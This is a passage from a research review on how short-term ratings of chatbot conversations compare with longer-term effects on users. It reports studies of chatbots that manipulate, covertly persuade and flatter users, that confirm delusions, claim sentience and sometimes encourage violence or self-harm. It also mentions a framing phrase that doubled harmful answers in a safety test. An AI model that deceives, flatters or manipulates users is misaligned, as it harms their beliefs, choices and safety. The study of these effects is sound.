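| Strengthened an existing opinion | More often with both versions | More often with both, especially the manipulative one | Less often with the goal-only version |
| Switched sides | More often with both versions | More often with both versions | More often with the manipulative version |
| Made a commitment | More often with both versions | No clear difference | No clear difference |
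| Gave up money | No clear difference | More often with both versions | No clear difference |

The chatbot could change opinions in every field, but it affected people's willingness to give up money only in investment. In public policy, people were more willing to sign a petition but not to pay for the cause. Measuring only opinions would have made the three fields look more alike than they were. Opinions also didn't reliably predict differences between countries. On health and public policy, Indian participants strengthened their opinions less often than other participants but made more commitments of both kinds.

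The experiments also tested a common assumption behind transcript ratings, that the worse a conversation reads, the more harm it does. In the public-policy chats, another language model found manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of replies from the chatbot instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent from the chatbot given only a goal. Yet the two chatbots didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions or actions on public policy.

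Some tactics may even have backfired. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues still count manipulation as a harm in itself, because it bypasses a person's reasoning even when it fails. A transcript rating can measure that kind of harm directly, but it can't reliably show which chatbot will change people's minds.

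Users' own ratings matched the effects somewhat better. People found the chatbot less knowledgeable, helpful, enjoyable and engaging on health than on the other two subjects, and it also influenced them least on health. The researchers suggest that the model's built-in caution about health made it repetitive. But the cards were also unusually persuasive on health, which would make any chatbot look weak by comparison, and three subjects are too few to establish a pattern. If dull conversations do influence people less, making a health chatbot more engaging could improve its ratings while also making it better at steering people towards the wrong supplement.

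## Do the effects of one conversation last or build up over weeks?

An effect seen right after a chat may be gone by the next morning, or it may grow as the person keeps using the chatbot. Several randomized trials have followed people for two to eight weeks. In some, people had a single conversation and answered follow-up questions weeks later. In others, they talked to a chatbot every day or every few days.

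### Three weeks of flattery

Before their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues ran single sessions in which 391 people discussed a personal situation with a flattering or a neutral chatbot. People rated the flattering one higher for emotional support (d = 0.54), recognising their strengths (d = 0.73) and making them feel sure what to do next (d = 0.39), but not for information. In a separate survey of 228 people, the two areas where the flattering chatbot had its largest advantages, recognition and emotional support, mattered far more to people when they came from someone close than when they came from AI.

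In the trial, people in the three chatbot groups each had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns. They found the flattering chatbot more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after using it, and were more willing to act on its advice. Their sense that it understood them grew over time, although it kept no record of earlier chats. The other session ratings stayed flat or fell slightly.

Outside the chats, most things didn't change.

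| Outcome | Flattering compared with neutral (d) | Statistically significant? | Main outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the chatbot for advice rather than friends and family | 0.19 higher | Yes | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No | Yes |
| Intellectual humility (accepting that one may be wrong) | 0.01 higher | No | Yes |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No | Yes |
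| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.20 lower | Yes | No, exploratory |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No | No |

The drop in satisfaction is the most worrying result, but also one of the less secure ones. The researchers planned to analyze satisfaction, but not as a main outcome. They adjusted for comparing several chatbots but not for examining several outcomes, so chance is a more plausible explanation than it would be for a main outcome. They also left the group without a chatbot out of the weekly surveys that asked about satisfaction, so the result can't show whether people who use a flattering chatbot end up less satisfied than people who use none.

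Ibrahim and colleagues think people were comparing their friends with the chatbot. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points out of 7. In the flattering group, the gap was only 0.13 points. Statistically, the narrower gap accounted for 41 percent of the drop in satisfaction. That fits the explanation, but the researchers didn't set the size of the gap themselves, so something else could have affected both the gap and satisfaction.

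The effects on people's lives showed little sign of building up. The shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and then held steady.

After a single flattering chat, people expected to have a harder time making a friend or relative understand them, which is consistent with the later drop in satisfaction. But they also rated the flattering chatbot higher, and most chose to continue with that style, which would have suggested the opposite. A short study may reveal more about someone's social life if it asks about their friends than if it asks about the chatbot.

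### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied chatbots that act like friends by joking, claiming feelings and experiences of their own, and showing a personal interest in the user. The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity. This varied the friendliness in even steps, as a drug trial varies the dose.

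In the main trial, 2,028 adults in Britain talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a companion trial, another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

After the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the friendly versions had slowly fallen while ratings of the distant ones had risen at about the same pace. A one-time rating would have got the direction right but made the difference look nearly three times as large as it was a month later. Helpfulness ratings were more stable, and people found the friendly and distant versions about equally helpful all month.

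As the friendly versions lost some of their appeal, people became more attached to them. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with the friendly versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across the trial, and slightly faster with the friendly versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so a shorter trial could easily have missed it.

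The clearest evidence that effects build up comes from comparing the two trials. After a month of conversations, people who had used a friendly version wanted future AI companionship 5.8 points more than people who had used a distant one. Among people who had a single conversation a month earlier, the difference was 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. Beliefs about whether AI is really conscious followed the same pattern, with differences of 4.9 points after a month of use and 0.9 after one chat. Kirk and colleagues randomized how friendly the chatbot was within each trial, but not who joined which trial.

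Kirk and colleagues also tried to identify people who might be becoming dependent. They compared how each person's liking for the chatbot and sadness at the end of conversations changed over time, treating rising sadness as a sign of wanting the chatbot more. By this measure, 23 percent of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly version rather than a distant one, one extra person fell into this group.

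That estimate should be treated with some caution because it comes from a one-sided test, which makes it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. Also, someone who is sad to lose a daily chat may have no trouble stopping. The only measure of actual behaviour was whether people spent extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. Overall, 44 percent did, and the odds were about twice those after a single conversation. But on average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to a friendly version than to a distant one.

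None of this had a detectable effect on health. Friendliness changed emotional health, a combination of depression, anxiety and general well-being, by 0.00 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). It changed social health, a combination of loneliness and social connection, by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to make an average effect of 0.2 in either direction very unlikely. These results don't contradict those of the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which used a different kind of chatbot and measured satisfaction. But they don't support the idea that a drop in satisfaction turns into loneliness within a month.

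Feeling understood increased over three weeks with the flattering chatbot but declined over four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, fastest among people with friendly versions. People may tire of jokes and claims of lived experience sooner than they tire of agreement. The questions also differed, since Kirk and colleagues combined feeling understood with feeling connected to the chatbot.

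Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policy. After the first session, the personal group found the chatbot 3.9 points more likeable than the policy group did, but a month later their emotional health was slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal group's emotional health was about the same as that of people who had had only one conversation, so the personal chats may have failed to help rather than directly caused harm.

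One-time ratings did better at ranking the five versions. The moderately friendly version was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the friendliest was less engaging and produced less attachment. Ratings could therefore have helped a researcher identify the version people would become most attached to, as long as the researcher treated a high score as a warning. That version isn't far from what companies already sell. It was at 0.5 on the friendliness scale, and the median model released in 2025 was at 0.28.

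### Daily use, loneliness and the choice of confidant

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial conducted with OpenAI. The 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned participants a medium (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, non-personal or open). They measured outcomes including loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

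*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* reports a null result for the assigned conditions. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the result concerns only differences in how they used it. It doesn't show that using ChatGPT has no effect on loneliness.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another outcome for the same 981 people, so the two papers count as one trial. Participants said whom they would want to talk to about personal issues and could name more than one option.

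| Assigned topic | Named a chatbot, before and after | Named a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

A month of personal conversations seems to have made people more willing to confide in a chatbot and less willing to confide in a person. But at the start, 31.6 percent of the personal group already named a chatbot, compared with 20.2 percent of the non-personal group. With roughly 330 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

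Exclusions may explain this result. Shi and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only 981, leaving out those who missed too many tasks or hardly used the chatbot. If people who disliked confiding in a chatbot were more likely to give up when they had to do it daily, those who remained in the personal group would have been keener on it from the start. The researchers adjusted for people's initial preferences, which helps, but they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't measured.

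A single chat had an effect in the same direction in two of their shorter experiments. People shared a recent emotional experience for five minutes with either a chatbot or a stranger. When asked whom they would choose next time, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the chatbot picked a chatbot, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to the stranger. The size of this effect can't be compared with that of the month-long trial, because that trial had no group that talked to strangers. Both results reflect what people said they would do, and the researchers didn't track whom they later confided in.

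*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, to playing word games. The 183 participants did one or the other for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their loneliness, social health or relationships.

With 183 people, this trial had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a fairly large effect size of 0.4. It would usually have missed a small one of 0.2, which was the size of the drop in satisfaction with social contact in the flattery trial.

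The average change can also be zero when people change in opposite directions. Participants who saw Replika as more human-like said that it had affected their relationships more, for better or worse, and participants who most wanted company tended to see it as more human-like. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that this is how chatbots affect people's social lives. It's a reasonable idea to test, but these are correlations, and the people who saw Replika as most human-like may have been the most inclined to say that it had changed something.

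### Acting on the advice

People can act on a chatbot's advice in the weeks after a single conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the first group said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

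Of the people who had only talked about hobbies, 59.5 percent also said they had followed the advice. Some of the advice was probably easy to follow, and some people may have said yes because they thought the researchers hoped they would. The 16-point difference between the groups is therefore a better guide than the raw percentage to how much influence discussing a personal problem added.

This trial is also a rare test of whether people's one-time answers predict what they do next. People who said straight after the chat that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had. Their ratings of how safe, concrete or valuable the advice was did not clearly improve the prediction. Like the older research on intentions, this suggests that, at least for simple actions, asking people what they plan to do predicts their behavior better than asking how good the chatbot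 was.

Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. A researcher who measured well-being only on the first day might have warned people not to discuss their problems with a chatbot. The chatbot's advice brought no lasting benefit either, even though most people said they had followed it.

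Luettgau and colleagues also found that about 6 to 8 percent of people in each group got worse, meaning that they moved above the clinical cut-off for depression or anxiety or showed a meaningful rise in symptoms. Because the rates were similar in every group, most of these people would probably have got worse anyway. Without a control group, chatbots could have appeared to harm thousands of people per hundred thousand users.

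The trial still couldn't rule out a fairly common harm. If its nine groups were about equal in size, the control group had about 256 people, and a conventional test would have missed an increase of 3 percentage points more than half the time. An automatic filter also replaced any reply that looked harmful before the participant saw it. Without the filter, 22 people would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. They might have followed it, since more than 60 percent of people followed even the highest-stakes advice.

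Users may also prefer a chatbot that helps them less. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) built three versions of a WhatsApp exercise coach. They told the first not to show empathy and let the second respond as the model normally would. The third looked for remarks such as self-criticism and answered them as a health professional might. Over six weeks, 13 people used all three in turn. They struggled to tell the versions apart and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful, but their step counts rose more with the empathetic versions.

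If a large trial found the same result, it would clearly show ratings favouring the wrong product. With 13 people, a few good weeks or an unrelated change in one participant's life could produce the same pattern. People also carried their habits from one version to the next, so it is hard to tell whether a change came from the coach they were using at the time.

### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

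The largest gap between short-test and long-test results comes from a study of political persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, while the other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. The third group then had one openly persuasive conversation.

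Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single, openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation.

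As a warning against taking a laboratory result straight into ordinary life, this is convincing. But it doesn't show that persuasion wears off with time, because the groups differed in more than duration. One chatbot argued openly and the other had to hide what it was doing. The covert chatbot also had to wait for its subject. Suppose only one user in ten ever mentioned the policy, and the chatbot moved each of those users by 0.34 standard deviations. The average across all users would be 0.034, even though the chatbot was almost as persuasive as the open one whenever it got the chance. (The one in ten is invented.)

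A chatbot can be less persuasive when it hides its aim, even within a single session. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a 2026 shopping experiment, one product in five was sponsored. When people used a search page that gave sponsored products better placement, 22.4 percent picked one. More than half did so after talking to a persuasive chatbot, even when they knew in advance that it would promote certain products. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, which limits how hard it can push, the share fell to 40.7 percent.

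Hiding a chatbot's aim can also make it more persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people were less persuaded on British policy issues when a notice before the chat disclosed the chatbot's aim. So a chatbot with a hidden aim may lose influence by arguing too gently but gain some because users are less wary. The eight-week trial measured the combined effect of these two factors and how often the policy came up.

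Fading probably explains only part of the gap. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the same share lasted here, the effect of the open conversation would fall from 0.36 to about 0.13 to 0.15 after a month, still roughly four times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion.

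The result may not apply to flattery. A chatbot can flatter users by agreeing with them on almost any topic, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular policy coming up. The flattery also doesn't have to be hidden, since people tend to like it.

### Who stayed and what they talked about

People who leave a trial can distort its results, especially if they leave because of the chatbot. About 95 percent of participants came back for the follow-up by Luettgau and colleagues, and 89 percent completed the month-long study by Kirk and colleagues. In the flattery trial, 84.3 percent of the chatbot users finished all 12 sessions, and similar numbers dropped out from each of the three chatbot groups. That's reassuring but not conclusive, because the unhappiest users might have left one group and the busiest users another. The ChatGPT trial is the most vulnerable to distortion, because its analysis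 covered only 39 percent of the people who enrolled.

The topics weren't typical either. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote all 16 about decisions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. That was sensible, since flattery matters most when the user is making a mistake. But few people bring a chatbot 12 such dilemmas in three weeks, so the trial may overstate the effect on an ordinary user. The effect may be larger than in the trial for someone whose chatbot remembers all their previous quarrels.

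Studies that assign people to a chatbot also differ from real life, where most users choose to talk to one. In five-minute conversations studied by Shi and colleagues, people rated the chatbot above a human listener only if they had wanted to talk to a chatbot. The chatbot scored the same on an automated check of empathy whether or not people had wanted it, so the difference probably came from the users. Ratings from assigned participants may therefore be lower than the most willing users would give, and those users are also the most likely to keep using chatbots.

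Most of these trials involved between five and twenty minutes of conversation at a time, and the longest lasted eight weeks. They provide little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night, or about effects after a year. The trials of repeated use also took most of their final measurements as the chats ended, so they can show that attachment grew during the month but not whether it had faded by the following month.

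### Early results and later outcomes

The table compares each early result with what researchers found later. "Absent" means they found no later effect they could distinguish from chance. Some trials have several rows because their results depend on the outcome measured, so counting rows would give those trials too much weight. The outcomes are also too different to plot on one graph and summarize with an R².

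| Trial and comparison | Early result | Later result | Later compared with early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues: flattering or neutral chatbot | People found the flattering one more helpful and understanding | They still did in the third week | Same direction |
| Same trial | Same | Lower satisfaction with social contact | Reversed, on an exploratory measure |
| Same trial | Same | No clear change in humility, time with others or feeling understood by them | Absent |
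| Kirk and colleagues: friendly or distant chatbot | Friendly versions 11 points more engaging | 4 points more engaging by session 20 | Same direction, faded |
| Same trial | Same | No clear change in emotional or social health | Absent |
| Same trial: personal or policy topics | Chatbot 3.9 points more likeable after personal topics | Slightly worse emotional health | Reversed, but very small |
| Fang and colleagues: different voices and topics | No single-chat group | No significant effect of assignment on loneliness or dependence | Absent |
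| Shi and colleagues: a single chat with a chatbot or a stranger, then the same month-long trial as in the row above | More people wanted a chatbot next time | More people wanted to confide in a chatbot after a month of personal topics | Same direction |
| Guingrich and Graziano: Replika or word games | No single-chat group | No significant effect on social health | Absent |
| Luettgau and colleagues: one chat about a problem or a hobby | Slightly lower well-being after discussing a problem | No difference after two to three weeks | Faded |
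| Same trial, comparing individuals | Some intended to follow the advice | They more often said they had followed it | Same direction |
| Menzel and colleagues: one breakup session or a survey | Less distress after a week (d = 0.70) | Less distress after about a month (d = 0.26) | Same direction, faded |
| Li and colleagues: exercise coaches with and without empathy | Version without empathy often rated more engaging and useful | Steps rose more with empathy | Reversed, but with only 13 people |
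| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*: one persuasive conversation or none | Opinions moved | 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month | Same direction, faded |
| Velez and colleagues: open or covert persuasion | One open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations | Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved them by 0.034 | Same direction, about a tenth of the size, but with a different kind of persuasion |

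## What do logs of real conversations show that ratings miss?

Unlike the trials, field logs record conversations that people started for their own reasons. Some run to hundreds of messages. In others, a conspiracy theory grows a little with each reply, or a user comes back to complain that the advice went wrong. These rarely happen in a 20-minute session with a paid participant.

### How researchers study a million conversations

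There are too many logs for people to read them all. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team assigned to review millions of ChatGPT messages that can't keep up with the disturbing ones. Reading logs also invades people's privacy, so researchers usually have language models do most of the reading.

The largest such study of harm is the one by Sharma and colleagues, two of whose four authors work at Anthropic. They worked in four steps:

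1. They drew a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.
2. A small, cheap model discarded conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user meant to do harm. This left 110,233, or about 7 percent.
3. A larger model rated each remaining conversation on seven scales, from "none" to "severe".
4. The larger model also summarised what had happened. Software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group, so the researchers could learn about patterns without reading anyone's chats.

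To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on the same seven scales. The larger model gave the same rating as this person 74 percent of the time and was within one step 96 percent of the time. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the small model had discarded about 12 percent of those the larger model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

That's good enough for finding broad patterns, but not for counting rare cases. The researchers put many severe-looking conversations in the test because a random 50 would have contained almost none. As a result, the test can't measure how often the model marks an ordinary conversation as severe by mistake. If it did so once in 2,000 conversations, mistakes would account for about two thirds of a reported rate of 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

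The main problem with logs is that they seldom show what happened after the chat, and better classifiers wouldn't solve that. If a user answers a draft message with "perfect, sending it now", the log doesn't even show whether they sent it.

### Disempowerment potential

Sharma and colleagues define people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead to one of these outcomes.

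| What the conversation could distort | Example of "moderate" | Example of "severe" | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot supports a questionable belief | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 0.076% | About 0.5% |
| Value judgments | The user regularly asks the chatbot who is right or wrong | The user trusts only the chatbot's moral judgment | 0.01 to 0.076% | About 0.5% |
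| Actions | The user regularly hands over important decisions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.01 to 0.076% | About 0.9% |

The last column is calculated from the number of conversations the researchers analysed in detail for each kind, so it may be slightly too low. The ratings describe the conversation, not its result. Sharma and colleagues compare this with visiting a doctor, who controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. That creates a risk, but most patients benefit from going.

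The risk varied by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5 percent of those about health. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use. A rating study that copied the ordinary mix of topics would therefore spend much of its budget on conversations where this risk is rare.

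The logs also contain sequences that a rater who sees a single reply would miss. Where beliefs were at stake, users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it. In most of the groups of conversations, the distortion grew as the chat went on. In one group, people who thought they were under surveillance had 30 to 50 or more exchanges with Claude, which called everyday coincidences a "SMOKING GUN" and seldom questioned whether the story was plausible. Claude agreed too warmly with what users already believed more often than it invented false information, which was rare.

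Logs sometimes include users' accounts of what they did next. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. In about 1 in 5,600, they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". Both rates are probably too low, because most people who regret something don't return to the same chat to report it. But the researchers had only a handful of real examples to test this part of the classifier on, so the rates could also be too high.

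### What people gave a thumbs-up

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up, whether they concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it can't be explained just by people rating relationship advice more generously than computer code.

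Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief still got more thumbs-up than average, but those in which users seemed to have acted against their values got far fewer.

The second result is partly built into the method, so it doesn't establish that people like bad advice until they try it. The researchers often recognised such actions by expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and someone who writes that is likely to press thumbs-down. The category leaves out people who followed the advice and were harmed without realising it, as well as those who never came back. The result for false beliefs is more informative, because a person who holds one doesn't know it is false. It fits the film-trivia experiments, in which people were most confident when the chatbot had misled them.

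Conversations in which users had apparently adopted value judgments that weren't their own also got few thumbs-up, but this result deserves little weight. The researchers never found a real example on which to test the classifier that identifies such conversations, and it detected none in the main sample of 1.5 million.

Logs also don't show whether a user who gave a conversation a thumbs-up would have liked a more careful one less. The experiments on flattery included that comparison, and people preferred the flattering replies. The logs show that something similar happens when people bring their own problems to a real product.

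### Who presses the button

Most users never rate anything. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed how 372 professional programmers used a coding assistant. Their software could detect from the wording whether the programmer was pleased or annoyed in about 8 percent of interactions. That was more than 13 times the rate of explicit feedback, which was therefore about 0.6 percent. People may rate a chatbot more or less often when they are talking about a divorce than when they are fixing code, but the difference would have to be very large for most of them to leave ratings.

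The conversations people rate aren't typical. A small model that screened Claude conversations for anything worth a closer look kept about 22 percent of the rated ones, compared with 7 percent of ordinary ones. The two samples may cover different months, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The mix of rated conversations also changes over time. Moderate and severe potential became more common during the year, rising sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but Sharma and colleagues give other possible reasons. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or the models may have made fewer plain mistakes for people to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback. A company that looked only at its thumbs data couldn't tell whether its chatbot had become more harmful or the people giving ratings had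 changed.

Many companies train chatbots using a preference model rather than raw thumbs-ups alone. This model learns from people's choices to predict which of several replies they would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one such model rated disempowering replies more highly, as users appeared to. They had Claude write 3,600 sample conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and another model labelled which ones were disempowering.

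The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, selected the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets. The proportion of selected replies that were disempowering barely changed as the sets grew. The model was therefore less biased towards disempowering replies than the thumbs data would suggest, but it also did little to filter them out.

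The labels were noisy, which could have hidden a real preference. Two replies with the same advice sometimes got different labels only because one included a phrase like "but you know best". The prompts were also artificial, so the test can't show how often a preference model would choose badly in ordinary use.

### Logs from people who say they were harmed

A random sample contains few people in serious trouble. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) looked for such people directly in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people. Some volunteered through a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. After reading samples of the logs, the researchers listed 28 things a user or chatbot might do and used a language model to check every message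 for each one.

On 560 labels that the researchers also assigned by hand, they agreed with the model nearly as much as with one another (0.57 versus 0.61 out of 1), though neither figure is high.

Several things recurred:

- More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy.
- In 21 percent of their messages, the chatbots presented themselves as sentient.
- About 16 percent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking.
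- Conversations went on much longer after either side had expressed romantic interest or friendship.
- When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

When users wrote about suicide, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings but in a few cases encouraged self-harm. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

These figures can't show how common such harm is, because nobody knows how many users the 19 people came from. The researchers also left out logs without signs of delusion, which is why all 19 people in the sample had delusions. The percentages are shares of messages, so a few people who wrote a great deal could dominate them.

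The logs also can't establish causes. Sycophancy appeared in 80 percent of messages, but there were no logs from similar people who came to no harm. If those people's chatbots were just as sycophantic, sycophancy wouldn't explain why some users developed delusions and others didn't. Moore and colleagues also caution that romantic messages might prolong a conversation or might simply be more likely once a conversation is already long.

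The logs show that these conversations happen and how they go. Journalists had investigated some of the cases and confirmed events that the users described. Most raters would surely recognise a reply that encourages violence as unsafe. Short studies miss this kind of harm mainly because their participants are unlikely to get such a reply.

### Safety tests and a real mental-health app

Safety testers try to fill that gap by deliberately sending a chatbot dangerous requests. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compares four published test sets to 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot designed for mental-health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the company partly funded a fifth author's research.

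Ash and nearly all the general-purpose models scored close to 100 percent on two of the test sets, so those tests could no longer distinguish between them. A third test set contained 30 requests about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Ash gave a potentially harmful answer 6 percent of the time, compared with between 17 and 52 percent for six general-purpose models. But adding "This is for a presentation" doubled Ash's rate to 12 percent, and raised its rate on self-harm requests from 0.4 to 10 percent. Because one short sentence can change the score this much, the score is not a very reliable guide to what happens when thousands of people phrase things in their own way.

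The fourth test measured how directly the models answered questions about suicide. Ash gave direct answers to only 5 percent of the least risky questions, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year. Stamatis and colleagues accept that this could be sensible caution or just avoidance.

For the real conversations, which users had agreed to share, the researchers checked whether people who wrote about suicide or self-harm got crisis resources, such as a helpline number. Ash can offer these itself, and a separate safety classifier monitors the user's messages and can show a banner. An AI judge flagged 800 of the 20,000 conversations. The safety classifier had already caught 456 of these, and clinicians read the rest. They found 80 in which the user really had written about suicide or self-harm, and Ash itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. In the other three, all about self-harm,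 the user got none.

In one of the three conversations, the user left positive feedback, saying that an urge to cut had gone away after talking to Ash. The clinicians still counted the conversation as a failure because Ash hadn't mentioned a helpline, although the same user had received crisis resources a week earlier and received them again three days later. The feedback is evidence that the user felt relief that morning, and the clinicians' label suggests that something was missing, but neither shows whether the user was safer a month later.

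Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations from the set, without knowing what the AI judge or the classifier had decided. Six mentioned suicide or self-harm, and the users got crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, failures occur in no more than about 0.5 percent of all conversations. For a person at risk, the share of risky conversations that go wrong matters more, and with only six cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share runs from 0 to 46 percent. The larger audit suggests the true share is far lower, but it relied on the AI judge to find the cases, and the best evidence that the judge finds most of them comes from the same six conversations.

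The study's tests and audit differ too much to show clearly whether the tests predicted how Ash behaved in real use. The test sets mostly counted harmful or direct answers, while the audit counted missing helplines. The tests also ran Ash without its safety classifier. Because the audit covered only Ash, it can't show whether the general-purpose models that did worse on the tests also do worse with real users.

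The audit found language that a test writer would be unlikely to think of. One user had invented a code that used shapes and symbols for things like suicidal thoughts, and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote in code alone, the safety classifier missed it, but Ash interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources. Researchers can use such discoveries in their tests. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has used anonymised information about real ChatGPT and Claude conversations to make its simulated users more realistic.

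### How many users show signs of crisis?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 560,000 ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million express suicidal intent, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time. The table lists these figures alongside those from the other two sets of logs.

| Logs | What they show signs of | Rate | Counted per |
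|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | User in a week |
| ChatGPT | Suicidal intent | 0.15% | User in a week |
| ChatGPT | Heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot | 0.15% | User in a week |
| Claude | Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% | Conversation |
| Ash | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 1% (6 of 600) | Conversation |

These rates don't show which chatbot has the most users in crisis. If someone has 20 conversations in a week and mentions suicide in one of them, a rate per user counts that person, while a rate per conversation counts one conversation out of 20. The definitions also differ, and people go to Ash because they want help with their mental health.

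More importantly, none of these figures measures how often chatbot use causes harm. Many of these people were probably in crisis before they opened the app, and the conversation may have helped some of them. The logs also miss people who are in danger but don't mention it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update led to 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. That is probably a real improvement, but the figure is another measure of text and doesn't show how many users fared better.

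Ordinary preference ratings might have missed such an improvement. OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", part of its work on recognising risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. This reassured OpenAI, which didn't want to make ordinary conversations worse, but it also means that a change meant to protect people in rare, dangerous conversations could leave the average rating unchanged.

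### What people don't notice about their own use

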